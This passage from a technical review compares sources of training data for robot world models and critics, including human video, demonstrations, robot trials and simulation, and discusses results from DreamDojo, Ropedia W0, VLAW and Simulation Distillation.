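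HaWMPO's detector needs only one world model, but its score measures how closely a segment is likely to match real images, not how likely the predicted outcome is to be right. To test such a score, Yu and colleagues suggest discarding the model's most uncertain rollouts and checking whether the remaining predictions are more accurate. WHALE, a world model for training policies on recorded data, is one of the few models in their survey whose developers measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

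## What data these models should be trained on

The errors of world models and critics depend heavily on the recordings they learn from, and developers can choose among several kinds.

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web video | enormous quantity and variety | robot actions, a robot's viewpoint |
| First-person human video | hands at work, filmed from head height | robot actions, robot bodies |
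| Demonstrations by people steering a robot | exact robot actions | failures, variety |
| The robot's own trials | actions, failures and recoveries | speed, since people must supervise and reset |
| Simulation | unlimited runs with exact labels | accurate friction, contact and soft materials |

Human video is far easier to collect than robot recordings. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) assembled 44,711 hours of first-person video for *DreamDojo*, whereas AgiBot World, a large public robot collection, has 2,900 hours. At three hours a day, the figure Jim Fan mentioned, one robot would need 41 years to record as much. They estimate that the video covers about 6,000 skills, compared with 87 in AgiBot World. But raw video shows what happens without recording the control actions that produce it, as the humanoid robot maker 1X points out.

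### The case against substitutes

In the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence argues that simulation, human video and recordings made with hand-held grippers are poor substitutes for real robot experience. He says substitute data can teach a robot only behaviour that the substitute can show, that works on the real robot, and that the model can't tell apart from real robot behaviour. More capable models are better at spotting the difference, so the range of behaviour they can learn from substitutes is smaller.

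If people in videos lift cups by hooking a finger through the handle, a model that recognises human hands can learn that hands do this and that grippers do whatever the few robot recordings show. The videos then have little effect on how it moves a gripper. Researchers can hide the difference, for example by masking the hands, but this removes useful information. Levine calls this lobotomizing the model, and concludes that substitute data should supplement robot data, not replace it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that robots with basic competence will go to work and improve from the experience they collect there.

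Levine commented under the essay that, of the readers who found it obvious, about half thought it obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. One reader objected that a human hand resembles a five-fingered robot hand more than a two-fingered gripper does, so for some robots, human video may be the closer substitute.

Gao and colleagues reply that the physics of handling objects is largely the same for people and robots. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds that copying human actions mixes what transfers to a robot, such as objects and the meaning of a task, with what doesn't, such as body shape and head motion. It therefore studies whether a policy learns more from human video if it must also predict how the scene changes.

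This reply is strongest for world models, because a pushed cup topples in much the same way whether a person or a robot pushes it. Developers who pretrain on human video then train on robot data, so they already use the video as a supplement. The practical disagreement is about how much robot data they still need.

### Turning video into action data

A world model has to learn what follows from an action, but most videos have no record of the actions. DreamDojo fills them in with *latent actions*. A separate network receives two consecutive frames, f_t and f_{t+1}, and compresses the change between them into 32 numbers, â. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and â. Training minimises

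error in reconstructing f_{t+1} from (f_t, â) + β · KL( q(â | f_t, f_{t+1}) ‖ p(â) )

Here q is the network's distribution over â, p is a fixed distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalises â for containing information. Encoding the cup's colour in â would add to this penalty unnecessarily, because the first frame already shows it. The first frame doesn't show how the hand will move, so â comes to represent mostly motion.

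Gao and colleagues then train the world model on the human videos, using â as the action. To adapt it to a robot, they replace the action input layer with a new one for the robot's commands and train the whole network further on that robot's recordings. However, â can also include other changes between the frames, such as a person walking past.

*Ropedia W0* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes actions explicitly. For every frame, the model receives the camera's position and direction, plus a drawing of the hand's or gripper's joints as they should appear in the image. A joint X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the camera appears F·X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With F = 500, a fingertip 10 cm to the right and 50 cm in front of the camera appears 100 pixels from the centre. The same calculation works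 for a gripper, so one model can train on people and many kinds of robot without a new input layer for each.

This approach needs far more preparation. Many public robot datasets lack reliable camera calibration, and the computed skeletons often did not line up with the hands and grippers in the images, so the team marked and corrected many joints by hand. The training data contain about 10,000 hours of human video and 3,000 hours of robot video.

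### How much robot data remains necessary

Gao and colleagues trained models on the same recordings of a Fourier GR-1 humanoid, with and without earlier training on human video. They scored the predicted videos by *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), where a gain of 3 decibels (dB) halves the squared pixel error. When the robot handled objects absent from its training data, pretraining on human video labeled with latent actions, which are inferred from the video itself, raised the score from 20.58 to 20.91 dB in one test and from 19.95 to 20.34 dB in another, or about 8% less error. Pretraining on human video without action labels added 0.22 dB in the first test and nothing in the second.

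On the DreamDojo test built to resemble its largest human dataset, pretraining on 55 hours of human video from the team's own laboratory raised PSNR by 0.35 dB, and adding the other 44,656 hours raised it by only another 0.10 dB. All these models trained for the same number of steps, so the largest mixture may have needed more. People also noticed improvements that barely changed PSNR. In side-by-side comparisons in unfamiliar scenes, volunteers preferred the physics of the two-billion-parameter DreamDojo to that of the model without human video 62.5% of the time.

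Liu and colleagues repeated the GR-1 test with smaller shares of its robot data. The table gives PSNR in decibels on the set recorded in the laboratory.

| Share of GR-1 data | DreamDojo, 14 billion | Ropedia W0, 5 billion | Ropedia W0, 14 billion active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18.98 | 20.85 | 23.03 |
| 10% | 19.35 | 21.02 | 23.15 |
| 100% | 21.41 | 21.74 | 23.22 |

The larger Ropedia model did better with 1% of the data than DreamDojo did with all of it, on this test set and the other two. DreamDojo still depended heavily on robot data. Its 14-billion-parameter version, trained on a tenth of the robot data, scored lower than the model trained on all of it without human video (20.58).

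The 1% figure understates how much robot experience Ropedia W0 needs, because the model had already trained on 3,000 hours of other robot recordings. The skeleton also shows the model where the gripper will be in every future frame, which helps its pixel-based score. On a test with eight types of body, removing the skeleton lowered the larger model's score by 3.8 dB, which is more than its lead over DreamDojo when trained on the full data.

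Results on robots are better evidence of usefulness. The Chinese outlet 智东西 reports in *NTU华人教授团队发布世界模型，五大评测领先英伟达Cosmos 3* (2026) that starting Fast-WAM from Ropedia W0's weights raised a Unitree G1 humanoid's progress on its tasks from 33.3% to 56.7%. It also raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 50.1% to 56.8%.

Liu and colleagues' results also allow a rough test of Levine's prediction. They scored each model after training it on human video alone and again after training it on the mixture of human and robot data. Both scores came before the model was trained on any data from the test datasets, which all feature humanoids.

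| Test (PSNR, dB) | 5 billion, human only | 5 billion, with robots | 14 billion, human only | 14 billion, with robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ψ₀ | 15.17 | 15.22 | 15.87 | 17.36 |
| ω-HOME | 17.35 | 17.82 | 18.40 | 19.55 |
| Xp-Teleop | 14.52 | 14.98 | 14.95 | 16.42 |

Robot data helped the larger model by 1.2 to 1.5 dB and the smaller one by at most 0.5 dB. This would fit with more capable models gaining less from training only on substitutes for robot data, though the larger model may learn more from any extra training. Human video did not hold the larger model back, since it beat the smaller one in every comparison. Once the larger model had trained on all the data from each test set, the earlier robot data helped it by only 0.1 to 0.5 dB.

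### What more human video does not teach

*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 on 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours of human video. It tested each version on 150 clips from different places, people and cameras. It scored how well the predicted outlines of hands and the objects they handled matched the true outlines, dividing the area the two outlines shared by their combined area. Because of errors in tracking outlines, even perfect predictions would score about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

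The models came close to their limit on hands. With a skeleton drawing as input, 300 hours of video gave the accuracy that took about 15,000 hours without it, and both approaches levelled off at about 0.80. For objects, the skeleton version gained 0.056 between 300 and 3,000 hours and 0.035 between 3,000 and 30,000, reaching 0.527. The team fitted the curve

S(D) = S∞ − c·D^(−α)

where D is the hours of video, c and α are fitted constants and S∞ is the level that the score approaches. The result for objects was 0.565. If each tenfold increase keeps adding five-eighths of what the previous one added, 300,000 hours would gain only about 0.02 more.

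In one example, the model places the hands almost exactly right but gets the shape of the paper they are folding wrong. Friction and similar properties are hard to infer from images, and Dong and colleagues point out that the hand also hides the point of contact. Quadrupling the number of parameters raised the ceiling for objects by only 0.034. Training with extra noise where objects move raised the score at 30,000 hours from 0.527 to 0.546.

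Human video still helped when the models were adapted to a simulated humanoid. The study measured how often success or failure in the models' videos matched the simulator's result. Agreement rose from 67% to 71% with 30,000 hours of human video, and to 81% with the skeleton and the new training method. For objects, changing how a model learns may help more than adding human video. The study doesn't show what robot data would add, because it varied only the amount of human video, and larger amounts also came with more training steps.

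### Why failures matter

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how the scarcity of failures in demonstrations affects the world model Ctrl-World. They trained it further on 25 demonstrations of each of five tasks, either with or without data from the robot's own trials, and replayed recorded movements inside it. Of the 50 clips showing contact with objects, 30 came from real attempts that succeeded and 20 from attempts that failed.

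| Training data | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and trials | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

Of the 39 successes predicted by the model trained only on demonstrations, 11 (28%) were failures that a policy might imitate, compared with one of 27 (4%) for the model trained on trials. The second model also had more recordings overall, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain why failures predicted as successes became rare while successes predicted as failures became slightly more common.

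DreamDojo shows a milder form of the same bias. Its estimates of how well different versions of a fruit-packing policy would do correlated with the real results at 0.995 but were often too high. Gao and colleagues suggest adding runs of the policy to the training data.

A critic trained only on demonstrations has a similar gap. If every recording ends with the cup on the shelf, the return depends only on the time left. Nothing in the data teaches the critic to give a toppled cup a low value, so its estimate for one is a guess. This is one reason why π\*0.6 learns from its own failed trials and RoboReward creates failure examples by relabelling successes.

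Simulation can produce failures easily, though with inexact physics. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek et al., 2026) first trains an expert policy in a simulator and saves its earlier, worse versions. To record data for robot-arm tasks, it starts half the runs with a worse version. It also adds random noise to the movements for one to five steps at a time, with five to ten undisturbed steps in between. On average, 7.5 of every 10.5 steps are undisturbed, and the expert takes half of those, so about 36% of the actions are optimal.

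These recordings train a world model that predicts latents, along with a reward model and a critic. The simulator supplies exact rewards, and the expert's own value function supplies the critic's targets, even for the bad runs. The robot then plans by search, much as TD-MPC2 does. On the real robot, only the part of the network that predicts the next latent keeps learning, using data the robot has just collected. Levy and colleagues freeze the reward model and the critic because these only need to rank situations correctly. For example, a peg near its hole is better than a peg on the floor, even if the simulator's friction is wrong.

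In simulation, they compared this mixture with the same amount of expert data.

| Pretraining data | Peg insertion | Table leg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full mixture | 90% | 85% |
| Half the mixture | 72% | 61% |
| A tenth of the mixture | 6% | 2% |
| Expert runs only, full amount | 10% | 5% |

A model trained only on expert data did about as badly as one trained on a tenth of the mixture. A planner tries many movements that an expert never would, and a model trained only on the expert's successes can't predict which of those movements will fail.

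Levy and colleagues' method adapted to real robots with 15 to 30 minutes of data per task. They tested it on peg insertion, attaching a table leg, and walking a four-legged robot over a slippery slope and over foam. It typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method. On the slope, the pretrained model predicted firm footing where the foot slipped, and after the update it predicted the slip. When the team let the critic learn on the real robot as well, performance collapsed. But a frozen critic also limits the robot's improvement once the critic can no longer distinguish good runs from better ones. The method also needs a simulator for each task, so it suits pegs and table legs better than towels, which are harder to simulate.

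### Updating the model along with the policy

Even a world model trained on failures becomes outdated when the policy improves, because the policy starts to visit situations that the recordings barely cover. In the cup example, the original policy grasped the handle in 10% of runs, so 50 recorded runs would contain about five handle grasps. If practice raises that share to 45%, nearly half of the imagined runs depend on what the model learned from those five. Recording another 50 runs with the improved policy would add about 22 handle grasps.

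VLAW therefore updates the world model and the policy in turn, starting from π0.5 trained on 25 demonstrations per task.

1. The robot makes 50 attempts at each task, and a person marks each as a success or a failure.
2. The world model trains on these attempts together with the Droid recordings, which keep it from fitting the new data too narrowly.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each task inside the model.
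4. A vision-language model, itself trained on the marked attempts, picks out the imagined successes.
5. The policy learns to imitate the real and imagined successes, and the cycle repeats with the new policy.

The untrained judge in step 4 accepted eight of 18 failed attempts in a test that asked for a plain yes or no. Guo and colleagues therefore trained it on the robot's attempts and accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which produced far fewer false successes. They ran two rounds on stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle, and compared VLAW with a policy that imitated only the real successes.

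| Method | Real attempts per task | Drawing a circle | Average of five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 0 | 22% | 46.0% |
| Imitating real successes, round 1 | 50 | 46% | 64.8% |
| Imitating real successes, round 2 | 100 | 56% | 75.2% |
| VLAW, round 1 | 50 | 68% | 74.4% |
| VLAW, round 2 | 100 | 78% | 86.8% |

After one round, VLAW did about as well as plain imitation did after two, so the world model roughly halved the number of real attempts needed. The final gap of 11.6 points is too large to be due to chance, with 250 trials behind each average. (The abstract gives the total gain as 39.2 points, but these averages differ by 40.8.)

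Unlike the WoVR tests, the VLAW experiment doesn't show how much the second update to the world model mattered, because no version kept the first model for both rounds. All the VLAW results also come from tasks the world model had trained on, so they don't show how many attempts a new task would need.

### A fair comparison of mixtures

Developers now combine most of these sources. *LDA-1B* (2026) uses more than 30,000 hours of human and robot recordings and gives data of different quality different roles in training. AgiBot's τ0-WM uses about 27,300 hours of demonstrations, hand-held-gripper recordings and human video, and learns to estimate task progress partly from failures. *WoW* (2025) argues from its own results that large-scale real-world interaction is central to physical intuition in AI. These projects differ in architecture, robots and tests as well as data, so comparing their scores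 can't show which mixture of data is best.

A decisive experiment would train one architecture on several data mixtures, each dividing the same collection budget differently among human video, demonstrations, robot trials and simulation. The budget would be fixed because an hour of human video is far cheaper than an hour of robot trials. The team would repeat this at several model sizes, because Levine's argument implies that substitutes for real robot data help less as models grow. It would then test the models on real robots performing tasks absent from all the training data, and measure how well they predict failures and how much they improve a policy.

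Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Dong and colleagues varied only human video, Levy and colleagues varied only simulated data, and Guo and colleagues added robot trials without testing other uses of the same effort. The number of real trials required is probably part of the reason. Comparing four mixtures at three model sizes, with 250 real trials each as in VLAW, would take 3,000 trials for the final test alone.
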